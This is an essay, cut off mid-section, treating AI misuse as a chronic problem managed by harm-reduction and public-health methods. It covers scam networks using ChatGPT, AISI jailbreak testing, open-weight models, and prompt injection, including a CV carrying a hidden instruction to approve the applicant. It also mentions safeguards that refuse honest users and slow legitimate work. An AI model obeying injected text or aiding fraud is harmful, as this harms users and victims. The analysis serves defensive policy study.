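# Managing AI misuse as a chronic problem: what harm reduction and chronic disease care can teach

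## What it means to treat AI misuse as a chronic problem

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm others or break the law. Examples include fraud, hacking, harassment and deception. Developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards, or measures that make it harder, such as training models to refuse certain requests, filtering user inputs and model outputs, and monitoring and banning accounts. No known combination of safeguards stops all misuse. Developers and governments can keep looking for one that does. They can also manage misuse indefinitely so that it does less damage, borrowing from the branches of public health that deal with problems nobody expects to end soon, chiefly drug-related harm and long-term illness. Public health scholars have already proposed this approach for AI governance.

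In 2025 OpenAI banned a scam operation, probably based in Cambodia, from using ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), the operators used ChatGPT to write text messages and sent them in bulk to American phone numbers, including an OpenAI investigator's. The messages invited people to WhatsApp groups with names close to that of a real investment firm. In the groups, half a dozen accounts chatted about investing, some confident and some nervous, but the scammers had written the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in one block. When WhatsApp banned the groups, the operators put out messages blaming a competitor for false reports. OpenAI says scam centres very often respond to disruption by trying to start again with some of their habits changed. Some had begun telling the model to remove em dashes, which readers had come to associate with AI writing.

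Ten months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described another Cambodian network, this one around the border city of Poipet. The network ran fake romances, fake gold trading, fake gambling bonuses and fake police fines, and may have been in contact with hundreds of targets. OpenAI banned the accounts, shared what it knew with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the group to regain access. OpenAI does not report that the group came back or promise that it won't.

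Someone trying to end a scam operation wants arrests, a closed compound and a permanent ban, and will count a ban that lasts three weeks as a failure. Someone trying to keep the damage low will see some value in those three weeks of interruption, and will want to know how many people paid before the ban, how much they lost, what it cost the operators to rebuild and how quickly their next accounts will be found. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, which matters for the second goal but not the first. That estimate is the company's own and counts uses, not money saved. The police can pursue the first goal while a developer works on the second.

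Some misuse, called residual misuse, remains even when all safeguards in use are working as intended. The scammers mostly asked ChatGPT for simple things, especially translation, and a polite message about gold prices looks the same whether a broker or a scammer wants it translated. A model that translates the message has not malfunctioned, so residual misuse calls for a different response from a broken filter, which an engineer can fix.

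Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, add to the misuse that remains despite safeguards. Their developers cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies, withdraw them, or stop misuse by banning accounts. Even when a company hosts its own model, a ban may only push the misuse elsewhere, an effect known as displacement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes a growing number of offenders who already appeared to use several models.

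### Harm reduction

*Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter in the US Institute of Medicine's 2001 report on tobacco, *Clearing the Smoke*, defines a harm reduction policy as one that openly assumes a behaviour may continue and aims to lower the total of its bad consequences, including those that come from continuing. The chapter adds that the name describes an aim. Whether a given policy reduces harm is usually impossible to know in advance, and a policy aimed purely at abstinence may turn out to do best. A strict ban can therefore be justified on harm-reduction grounds, which people miss when they treat the term as a synonym for leniency.

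*Accelerating harm reduction interventions to confront the HIV epidemic* traces the idea of harm reduction, which is older than the name, to 1926, when the president of Britain's Royal College of Physicians proposed treating opium addiction with morphine or heroin. AIDS turned the idea into a movement. Drucker and Crofts (2017), in *Are we anywhere near there yet?*, call the disease the principal reason for harm reduction's birth in the mid to late 1980s. Des Jarlais, Pinkerton and colleagues (2013) write in *30 Years on Selected Issues in the Prevention of HIV* that the problem looked frightening but small in 1981, when doctors identified the first AIDS cases among people who inject drugs. An antibody test soon showed that more than half of the people who injected drugs in New York and Edinburgh, and a third of those in Amsterdam, already carried the virus.

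HIV was spreading through shared needles and syringes. Nobody could persuade everyone to give up drugs in time to stop it, but sterile equipment was available. Amsterdam had opened a needle and syringe programme (a service that gives sterile injecting equipment to people who inject drugs) in 1984, initially because of a hepatitis B outbreak and under pressure from a drug users' association known as the Junkies' Union. The Dutch expanded the service once HIV appeared, the United Kingdom ran a pilot and then a national scheme, and Australia also acted quickly.

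The British government's advisers on drug misuse concluded in a March 1988 report that HIV was a greater threat to public health than drug abuse, as Lord Ennals reminded the House of Lords that June (Hansard, 1988). Anyone who accepts that ranking can accept some continued injecting if it means fewer infections. Many Americans did not accept it. They worried that handing out syringes would encourage drug use, and federal policy barred spending on syringe exchange and even on research into it.

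One part of harm reduction does not carry over to fraud. Harm Reduction International's *What is Harm Reduction?* describes working with people "without judgement" and without requiring them to stop using drugs before they get help. That works partly because a person who injects drugs has good reason to want a clean needle. A scammer has no such reason to limit his victim's losses, because they are his income. AI policy can still borrow the practice of judging a measure by the total damage that follows from it, rather than assuming that the only good outcome is an end to all misuse.

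### Treatment without cure

Chronic disease care manages illnesses that patients will not get rid of. A person with type 1 diabetes takes insulin for life. The insulin keeps blood sugar within a range, which delays or prevents damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves, but it does not repair the pancreas, and the patient and clinic keep adjusting the dose for decades. HIV has also become a chronic condition wherever people can get the drugs. Antiretroviral treatment suppresses the virus, and Des Jarlais and colleagues assume in their modelling that successfully treated patients can no longer infect others. The virus returns if the patient stops taking the pills.

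Chronic disease care mostly adds long-term planning to harm reduction. A clinic books the next appointment before anything has gone wrong, and when a patient relapses, it changes the treatment rather than concluding that treatment was pointless. A developer that treated scam networks the same way would plan for a group's return as soon as it banned the group.

### Control, elimination and eradication

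Public health has precise terms for how far a campaign aims to go, and they could help people who argue about AI misuse. The standard definitions come from the March 1997 Dahlem Workshop on the eradication of infectious diseases, and Dowdle summarises them in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*. They distinguish a disease from the infection that causes it. Control can mean lowering incidence, the number of new cases in a period, or prevalence, the share of a population affected at a given time, or the illness and deaths that follow. Elimination and eradication both require an incidence of zero. For misuse, incidence might be the number of new scam accounts in a month, and prevalence the share of all conversations that serve a scam.

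| Term | What the campaign achieves | Must the work continue? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Cases, illness or deaths down to a locally acceptable level | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of disease | No new cases of the illness in a defined area | Yes | Neonatal tetanus |
| Elimination of infection | No new infections with the agent in a defined area | Yes | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | No new infections anywhere, permanently | No | Smallpox |
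| Extinction | The agent no longer exists, even in laboratories | No | None |

The third column matters most. Everyone can stop work only after eradication. A country that has eliminated measles still vaccinates its children because travelers can bring the virus back. By the same reasoning, a developer that had ended one kind of fraud on its own service would have eliminated it there, but would still have to run its filters because people could arrive from elsewhere and attempt it.

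Dowdle notes that the definitions of control and elimination also suit noninfectious diseases, which gives some support for applying them to behaviour. The vocabulary has never been completely settled, though. According to a report from CDC, the US public health agency, a group at a later conference wanted to replace "elimination" with "regional eradication". More usefully, the group said that "control" is a relative term and that anyone who uses it should put a number on the reduction they intend. "Locally acceptable" leaves a great deal open, because somebody has to decide what level of fraud is acceptable, and the victims may disagree.

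To treat AI misuse as a chronic problem is to aim for control.

### The arithmetic of total harm

If the target is not zero misuse, we need a way to tell better outcomes from worse ones. The usual method comes from Robert MacCoun, a psychologist and professor of law and public policy. His *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998) separates three ways of dealing with a risky behaviour: reduce how many people do it, how often they do it, or how much harm it does each time. He and the economist Peter Reuter then combined the three into a formula in which total harm is the number of people involved, times how often each one acts, times the average harm of each act. MacCoun and Martin (2008), in *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*, add that one should calculate this separately for each type of harm and sum the results.

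People multiplied by acts per person is simply the number of acts, so the formula shortens to

H = N × h

where H is total harm, N the number of acts and h the average harm per act. Suppose a measure makes each act less harmful by a share r, and suppose that, perhaps because of the measure, the number of acts rises by a share g. The new total is N(1 + g) × h(1 − r). That is smaller than the old total only if (1 + g)(1 − r) is less than 1, which rearranges to

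g < r / (1 − r)

If 1,000 acts of misuse cause an average of 10 units of harm each, total harm is 10,000. Suppose a measure halves the harm per act, but the number of acts rises by 20%. Total harm falls to 6,000 (1,200 acts at 5 units each), even though there is more misuse than before. The number of acts would have to double to cancel the benefit. With a measure that cuts harm per act by only 10%, a rise in acts of about 11% would cancel it. With one that cuts harm per act by 90%, acts would have to increase tenfold.

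So the larger the cut in harm (r), the less precisely the increase in misuse (g) needs to be known. If r is large, rough assurance that misuse will not increase dramatically is enough, but if r is small, the decision depends on a change in behaviour that would be hard to detect.

The same calculation works in reverse for measures that reduce the number of acts. If bans remove 30% of scams, total harm still falls unless the remaining scams each become about 43% more harmful, for example because their operators have moved to tools that nobody monitors. If the average rises only because clumsy beginners gave up, that does not count against the bans, since the remaining scams are no worse than before. N also has to include acts wherever they take place, because a developer that counts only its own accounts will treat acts that moved elsewhere as acts prevented.

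MacCoun (2011), in *Comments on "Rethinking America's Illegal Drug Policy"*, uses the formula to explain why arguments about drug legalisation keep repeating without being settled. One side talks about the likely rise in use and the other about the likely fall in harm per use. Both can be right, whether total harm rises or falls. Arguments over AI safeguards can become confused in the same way.

### Risk compensation

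Critics of harm reduction are right to take the quantity g seriously, because when an activity becomes less dangerous, people may do more of it or do it less carefully. This is called risk compensation. It can draw in newcomers who would otherwise have stayed away, keep people who would otherwise have quit, and bring back people who had already quit. In *Testing Drugs Versus Testing For Drug Use*, MacCoun (2007) distinguishes risk compensation from the worry that a safety measure "sends the wrong message" by implying approval. So g could rise because people expect the activity to harm them less, or because they think society is more accepting of it.

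The best-known evidence comes from cars. Drivers speed more in safer cars, but not enough to cancel the safety benefit. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman found that their behaviour more than cancelled it, which would mean that g had passed the break-even point, but *Principles of Harm Reduction* reports that a substantial later literature refuted him. One 1993 study estimated that air bags reduced deaths by between 13.8% and 26.1%, after allowing for the change in driving. The response varies in other areas. MacCoun notes that people smoke more when cigarettes have filters or less tar, but a review of school sex education programmes found no significant increase in intercourse in any of the 11 studies that had looked for one. The chapter also quotes a traffic researcher who observed that drivers do not measurably respond to safety features that they cannot see or that matter only once a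 crash has begun.

None of this gives a value of g for AI misuse, and there is reason to expect a different pattern, because an air bag protects the driver whose behavior might change, while in fraud the offender and the victim are different people. A measure that protects the victim, such as a bank's delay on large transfers, makes the scam less profitable and should, if anything, discourage it. Compensation by the offender becomes a serious possibility when a measure reduces the consequences for the offender, as when a developer replaces a permanent ban with a warning. Potential victims can also compensate, since people who believe that a filter catches every scam may read their messages less carefully.

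### Who bears the harm

A single total doesn't show who is harmed. In the air-bag study, the total improved because deaths inside cars fell, but deaths rose among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside them, who had not bought the safer car. Similarly, a safeguard on one popular service could protect its users but send scammers towards people elsewhere who are easier to rob.

The average also doesn't show how harm is spread among offenders. MacCoun and Martin point out that most people who use an illegal drug use little of it and that a small group of heavy users accounts for most of the damage, which is how cocaine-related harm in the United States stayed high while the number of users fell. But *Principles of Harm Reduction* attributes almost half the damage from alcohol to light drinkers, because there are so many of them. Developers should focus on a few organised groups if AI misuse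 resembles cocaine use, but a little friction for everyone may do more good if it resembles drinking. The formula also treats 1,000 frauds with a harm of 10 each as equal to a single disaster with a harm of 10,000, though many people would not consider them equal.

Controls also cause harm, which should count toward the total. When MacCoun, Reuter and the economist Thomas Schelling listed nearly 50 kinds of drug-related harm, they judged that more than half came mainly from the drug's illegality or the enforcement of the law. Controls on AI cause similar harm when a model refuses an honest user's request or a reviewer reads someone's private conversation.

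Measuring harm cannot answer every objection to this approach. MacCoun and Martin concede that their framework is of no use to people for whom certain moral beliefs outweigh any consequences, though they think such people are rare in arguments about drugs. They may be more common in arguments about AI misuse, because a developer that knows its model is writing letters for a thief can feel obliged to stop, even if the thief will switch to another model the same day and total harm will not change.

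The thief may not be there by choice. In the Poipet network, OpenAI found records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and conversations that referred to apparent detention and attempts to escape. It could not establish any one person's circumstances, but some of the people sending the messages were possibly prisoners. A count of the targets' losses would not include the harm to them.

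## Can AI misuse be eliminated?

Settling for control of AI misuse makes sense only if eliminating it is impossible, and people have wrongly thought that about other problems. Smallpox had killed people for centuries before the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicated it. If AI misuse resembles smallpox, planning to manage it forever would be a serious mistake.

Dowdle's account of the Dahlem workshop, the source of the definitions in the table above, also lists the three most important conditions for judging whether health workers can eradicate a disease. They need an intervention that interrupts transmission and practical tests that reliably find the infections that could spread. The germ must also depend on humans, with no animal reservoir and no ability to multiply in the environment. A campaign needs money and political support as well, but these cannot make up for a missing vaccine.

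### How smallpox met the conditions

One dose of smallpox vaccine gave years of protection, and manufacturers could freeze-dry it so that it survived tropical heat. The virus changed so little that the same vaccine worked everywhere. Detection was easy because smallpox caused a distinctive rash that villagers could recognise from a picture, and people without symptoms rarely passed it on. Polio is much harder to track, since most people who carry it never feel ill. Smallpox also had no reservoir outside humans. Yellow fever also infects monkeys, so it can return from the forest to a city that has eliminated it.

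These facts let the WHO's campaign, which intensified in 1967, work case by case. Teams looked for people with the rash, isolated them and vaccinated those around them. Every case came from an earlier one, so a chain of infection that ended could not restart. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and countries stopped vaccinating.

AI misuse cannot be eradicated, because it doesn't have to spread from person to person as an infectious disease does. Someone who has never met a scammer can think of a scam, so misuse could fall to zero one month and return the next. Eliminating it on one company's service or in one country is possible in principle, but would require a safeguard as reliable as an effective vaccine, a way to recognise misuse, and some way to deal with tools beyond any developer's control.

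### Safeguards that slow attackers down

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to give help its developer has tried to block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, its testers had found one for every system whose safeguards they had examined. The answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

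Breaking AI safeguards now takes much more effort, although they still fail completely if the goal is to eliminate misuse, as a vaccine can eliminate a disease. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons and similar misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system's safeguards and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break the later one's. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Most people who might try this are not experts and would presumably give up.

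However, the 40-fold figure partly reflects the difference between using a known attack and inventing one. The testers got into the earlier system through a weakness that was already public, but they had to develop a new attack for the later one. If somebody published the seven-hour attack, the next person might need only minutes, until the developer fixed the weakness. How quickly a company finds and fixes a weakness can matter as much as how hard it was to find.

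The comparison also comes from biology, one of the most heavily defended areas. In other areas, AISI usually found jailbreaks much more easily, and basic, widely available methods worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not much safer. In a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them, so companies can improve their defences by putting in more effort, but they cannot expect a model to be safer just because it is more capable.

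Results from 2026 are similar, with some signs of faster progress. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concluded that developers had made their systems more robust but that attackers still succeeded at a high rate. The Decoder reported that when AISI tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, AISI's experts built a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem. By July, two of the four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, withstood every attack its testers ran.

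OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the largest recent gain. On the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, its new model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the previous one. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly fivefold in one generation. Another proportional drop of that size would bring it below 2%.

Attackers can try again, however. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made n attempts would get through at least once with probability

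1 − 0.915ⁿ

which passes one half at the eighth attempt. At a 2% success rate it would take 35 attempts, which is still an afternoon's work. Real attempts are not independent, and a model that has refused a request may go on refusing it. A long run of refused requests is also just the kind of pattern that a company can notice, and OpenAI runs automated classifiers and account monitoring behind the model's own refusals. The formula does show why a low failure rate differs from immunity when the other side is persistent, and why the ability to stop someone after the fifth attempt is worth so much.

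In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, OpenAI says its cyber safeguards aim to make malicious use harder "at scale". The company had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It planned to keep searching for as long as the model was in use, and to reproduce, fix and retest each jailbreak that came in. A country that has eliminated measles does similar work to keep the disease from returning, but OpenAI has not eliminated misuse.

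### When the request looks innocent

A doctor could be fairly sure that a patient had smallpox from the rash, but someone reading a request to an AI model often cannot tell what it is for. A security engineer who wants to repair a flaw in a program may type the same words as a thief who wants to exploit it.

OpenAI had this problem with Astra, which can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, an ability defenders badly want. The company initially limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders through an access programme. It also warned ordinary users that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. OpenAI could have reduced these interruptions by blocking less.

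This trade-off helps explain why safeguards work better in some areas than others. AISI notes that a company can more easily block categories of request that have few harmless uses. Detailed help with a dangerous pathogen has relatively few, so developers can refuse much of it without upsetting many customers. But a polite message about gold prices has many harmless uses, and a filter that reads only the message can't tell whether a broker or a scammer is using it.

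Even when the text of a conversation contains signs of misuse, detection is hard because misuse is rare. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 serves a scam, and that a filter catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of honest conversations. Out of a million conversations, 100 serve scams and the filter catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 honest ones, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one honest conversation in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but any company looking for something rare among a very large number of conversations has this problem. It has to choose between annoying honest users with a strict filter and missing more scams with a looser one.

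Companies can detect more misuse by looking at the user as well as the request. For example, 1,000 similar messages about gold prices, written to strangers from one account in the voices of six different investors, are strong evidence of misuse, even if each message looks harmless alone. OpenAI now has Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that it considers higher risk, and it monitors more of those users' activity. This approach means more surveillance of people who may have done nothing wrong, and it works less well against offenders who spread their activity over many accounts or several companies' models.

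Offenders change their behaviour to avoid detection, as the scammers did when they told ChatGPT to take out the em dashes. A detector that works this year may fail next year because its success led offenders to adapt. Smallpox did not pose this problem, since people who had it could not make their rash look like something else.

### Open-weight models as a reservoir

Open-weight models can sustain AI misuse much as monkeys sustain yellow fever, because scammers whom every company has banned can carry on with a downloaded copy. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that motivated people can still find copies elsewhere. Users can also cheaply remove the refusals trained into the model and switch off any monitoring that came with it. If researchers find a new weakness, the developer cannot fix the copies that people already have.

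How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. Raschka (2026) published an estimate on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a general index of ability. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days (about three months) behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days (about six months) behind.

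The gap was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, as Raschka notes, so the gap with the laboratories' most advanced work could be longer. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, put the average gap at four months for January to May 2026.

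A general index can mislead about crime, since a model may do well at school mathematics and badly at breaking into networks. Open-weight models appear to lag somewhat further behind closed ones in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compared the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. On short tests of single skills, it matched closed models from four months before. On a simulated attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months before. AISI had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models from 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, reached a similar figure for GLM-5.2's successor.

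A gap of a few months can still be large when closed models are improving quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, even though it was probably the best open-weight model available. In April 2026, two closed models also made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, and AISI said its results did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jumps. However, the open-weight models' safeguards barely interfered with AISI's tests, and a run of the simulated network attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the older closed models in the comparison.

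The lag makes no difference to much everyday misuse. The Cambodian scammers mainly wanted translation, and open-weight models have been able to translate text messages for years. A lag of three or seven months protects people only from misuse that needs a new capability, such as finding flaws that no human has noticed, and it gives them only a little time to prepare.

One promising way to make open-weight models less dangerous is to keep harmful material out of the training data, so that the models never learn it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this prevented people from retraining a model for harmful purposes ten times more effectively than defences added later, though it may also remove useful abilities. Filtering suits rare technical knowledge but not general skills such as writing a convincing letter, because people wouldn't want a language model without them. Every developer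 of a capable open-weight model would also have to filter its data, because anyone could use a single unfiltered release.

### Prompt injection

In a related kind of attack, called prompt injection, the user is the victim. AI agents can browse websites, read email and take actions for their users, so they constantly process text that other people have written. An attacker can plant instructions in that text and hope that the agent will follow them. The user is not misusing the agent and may only have asked for a summary of the day's email, so bans and refusals aimed at users do little to prevent the attack. Security specialists have studied whether prompt injection can be eliminated more closely than they have studied the same question for misuse in general.

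In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on computer security, published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues that prompt injection may have no cure. It begins with the comparison to SQL injection that many security professionals make. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website asks for a customer's name and pastes whatever the customer types into a database command. Because the website treats data as an instruction, an attacker can type a command instead of a name, and the database may carry it out, exposing or altering everything it holds.

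Prompt injection looks like the same mistake. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may treat that line as an instruction, although it should treat the whole CV as data.

A database handles commands and data differently, so programmers could enforce the separation. They now use parameterised queries, which send the command and the customer's text separately, so the database can never interpret the text as a command. A language model, by contrast, receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV as a single stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in separation between the two. Developers can mark which parts are data, train the model to prioritise real instructions and try to detect attacks. These measures help, but in David C's view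 they impose a distinction that the technology does not have. He concludes that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection, and that an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the job.

OpenAI reached much the same conclusion that month by a different route. The company wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering (manipulating people into giving away information or access), "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. OpenAI explains why the comparison fits in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Early attacks were blunt commands, many of which models have learned to ignore. The most effective attacks now look like ordinary business correspondence with a plausible reason for the request.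 One such attack from 2025 worked half the time in testing. To catch these attacks, a filter has to recognise a lie, often without the facts that would expose it.

Office workers are vulnerable for similar reasons. They take instructions from their boss and information from strangers through the same inbox, and sometimes mistake one for the other. Companies have trained staff for decades to avoid this mistake without eliminating it, and mostly rely on limiting what any one employee can do alone.

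### The case for a cure

The history of SQL injection also supports the opposite view. According to David C, people first described the attack in the 1990s, it peaked around 2010, and for years websites kept leaking data because few had dealt with it. An observer in 2008 could reasonably have called it a chronic problem. Then better defaults and methods spread, and the attack is now rare. The fix was to separate data from commands, which worked better than any amount of filtering suspicious input would have. People who call a problem permanent may stop looking for a solution, and critics add that "never solved" is a convenient phrase for the companies responsible.

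Models are also becoming more robust to prompt injection. Bengio and colleagues present developers' own figures for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. In these figures, the success rate of attackers given ten attempts fell over time but stayed fairly high. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to these attacks than its predecessor.

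David C's argument is strongest for current models. He writes only that there is a "good chance" of no full solution, and a future design might separate instructions from data from the start. Even then, the separation could not be as clean as in a database. People want an agent to act sensibly on the emails it reads, so those emails have to influence it. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher whom Nolan interviewed, said one could call the weakness "a feature, not a bug". Researchers may well make prompt injection rare but not impossible, roughly as happened with SQL injection.

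Perfectly separating the user's instructions from all other text would not prevent misuse by users. A scammer who asks for a translation is the user, so the model would follow his instructions more reliably. Engineers could remove the technical cause of SQL injection, but fraud happens because someone wants another person's money, and the model is good at helping him for the same reasons that it is useful to everyone else.

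### Hosted models, open-weight models and society

For models that companies run on their own computers, elimination is a reasonable goal for a few kinds of misuse but unrealistic for most. Where a request has few honest uses and could cause severe harm, a developer can refuse broadly, monitor closely and keep making attacks harder. Even there, no developer has yet shown that it has reached zero misuse, and it would be hard to show. The WHO certified a region free of smallpox only after inspectors had searched for two years without finding a case, and they knew what a case looked like. Misuse can be harder to recognize, so a company that finds none may have missed it. For fraud, deception and much hacking, where honest and dishonest requests overlap, developers can control misuse of hosted models but can't realistically eliminate it.

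The developer of an open-weight model has far fewer ways to limit misuse. It makes its important decisions before release, when it chooses what to leave out of the training data, how to test the model, and whether to publish the weights. After release, it cannot tell whether misuse is rising or falling. Even control in the public health sense, which means counting cases and adjusting the response, has to come from banks, phone companies, software makers and the police.

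Society cannot eliminate AI misuse while people want to commit crimes and have capable models to use. The models will also become easier to get. AISI observes that the cost of building a system with any given ability has historically fallen quickly, which makes it harder to ensure that every system with that ability has good safeguards. Strong safeguards on the most advanced models can still delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widespread. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can use the new ability before most attackers have it. Current estimates put it at three to seven months, enough time to repair a good deal of software if people start at once. Although hacking continues, particular methods can also die out, as SQL injection nearly has.

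## Safer options for people who will act anyway: the needle exchange evidence

Because developers cannot eliminate most AI misuse, they might try to make some of it less harmful. Public health has tested that idea most thoroughly with needle and syringe programmes, which began about 40 years ago. The programmes appear to reduce HIV, and their effect on hepatitis C depends on how well they supply people. However, one economist has found that opening them in the United States led to more overdose deaths. AI has few equivalents of the sterile syringe, mainly because a syringe protects the person who takes it, while most AI misuse hurts somebody else.

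### How a sterile syringe prevents infection

Someone who injects with another person's used syringe may also inject any virus in the blood left inside it. Needle exchange programmes prevent infections by supplying sterile syringes, so people don't need to borrow used ones. The programmes can also help people who never visit them. Platt, Minozzi and colleagues (2017), in *Needle syringe programmes and opioid substitution therapy for preventing hepatitis C transmission*, explain that plenty of clean equipment shortens the time a contaminated syringe stays in use. A borrowed syringe is then less likely to carry a virus.

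Researchers often use "coverage" to mean the share of injections that people make with sterile equipment. Suppose someone borrows a syringe m times a year and has a chance q of infection each time. The chance of infection over the year is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

Higher coverage lowers m, but how much that helps depends on q, which is much larger for hepatitis C than for HIV. A syringe contaminated with hepatitis C is 5 to 20 times as infectious as one contaminated with HIV, according to *HIV control programs reduce HIV incidence but not HCV incidence*, a study from Vietnam. The table is for a person who injects 720 times a year and borrows a syringe whenever they lack a sterile one. The risks used for each borrowed syringe, 0.1% for HIV and 1% for hepatitis C, are invented, but the ratio between them is realistic.

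| Coverage | Borrowed syringes in a year | Yearly risk of HIV | Yearly risk of hepatitis C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 720 | 51% | over 99% |
| 50% | 360 | 30% | 97% |
| 90% | 72 | 7% | 52% |

Providing sterile syringes for half of injections cuts the HIV risk by about two-fifths but hardly changes the hepatitis C risk. People also share the containers, filters and water they use to prepare drugs, which can spread hepatitis C even when every syringe is sterile.

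High coverage requires easy access. Someone in withdrawal, or afraid of being caught with a needle by the police, may use whatever needle is nearest. Some early programmes limited how many syringes each visitor could take. Services have since added vans, vending machines and pharmacies, and many let visitors take extra syringes for friends. Even so, only 2% of people who inject drugs live in countries with high coverage, according to *Addressing policy barriers to scaling up needle and syringe programmes* (December 2025).

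A programme can qualify as "high coverage" while handing out few syringes per person. *High coverage needle/syringe programs for people who inject drugs* (Des Jarlais, Feelemyer and colleagues, 2013), a review of programmes in poorer countries, required a programme to reach half the local people who inject and to hand out at least 10 syringes per person per year, enough to last the person in the table five days.

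### The effect on HIV

*Effectiveness of needle and syringe Programmes in people who inject drugs* (Fernandes, Cary and colleagues, 2017) summarises 13 systematic reviews covering 133 relevant studies. Almost all the studies were observational. Researchers compared people who happened to use a programme with people who didn't, because randomly denying some people sterile needles would be unethical.

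Only one of the reviews pooled the HIV results statistically. People who used a programme had a 34% lower risk of infection than people who used one less or not at all (a ratio of 0.66). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from 0.43 to 1.01, so it just included no effect. The higher-quality studies pointed to a larger benefit (a ratio of 0.42, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.81), which is encouraging because a spurious benefit would more often shrink in better studies. Still, the reviewers rated the evidence as low quality, and Puzhko, Eisenberg and colleagues (2022) called it "tentative" in *Effectiveness of Interventions for Prevention of Common Infections Among Opioid Users*.

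Results also vary by place. Des Jarlais and colleagues found that newly reported HIV cases fell by 30% to 93% in Iran, Taiwan and Vietnam as programmes expanded, but rose by 38% in Lithuania. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, HIV prevalence among people who inject drugs rose from 49% to 64%.

Some of the clearest support for needle exchanges comes from Kenya. *Impact of scaling up harm reduction interventions on injecting risk behaviours* (Walker, Akiyama and colleagues, 2025) analysed six rounds of surveys and blood tests between 2012 and 2015, while the country was introducing its first exchanges. The share of people who had used an exchange in the past year rose from zero to at least 80%. The researchers matched 979 people without HIV across survey rounds, 30 of whom later became infected. People who used the exchanges had a quarter of the infection risk of those who didn't, with an uncertainty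 interval for that ratio of 0.09 to 0.58.

In the Kenyan data, people who used the needle programme without any drug treatment injected about 13% more often than people who used neither. This may be risk compensation, meaning that they started injecting more because it was safer, or heavier users may have been keener to collect needles. Either way, the researchers measured infections per person rather than per injection, so the lower risk already accounts for the extra injecting.

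Miami-Dade County opened Florida's first legal needle exchange programme in December 2016. *Exploring Sexually Transmitted and Bloodborne Infection Rates in Florida* (Elkamel, Meaders and colleagues, 2026) compared the county's HIV rate before and after the opening with the rates in five counties that had no programme. Miami-Dade's rate fell by about 11 cases per 100,000 residents relative to the others, roughly a quarter of its earlier level. The method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that all the counties would have followed the same trend without the programme.

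The syringe programme probably did not cause the whole estimated fall of a quarter. Packham (2022) reports in *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* that injecting accounts for only about a tenth of HIV cases nationally. Miami-Dade was also one of seven Florida counties prioritised in a campaign to end the HIV epidemic, and none of the five comparison counties was. When Elkamel and colleagues used a shorter period and added two neighbouring counties that opened programmes later, the estimated fall shrank to 2.7 per 100,000 and was no longer statistically significant.

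### Hepatitis C and the people who attend

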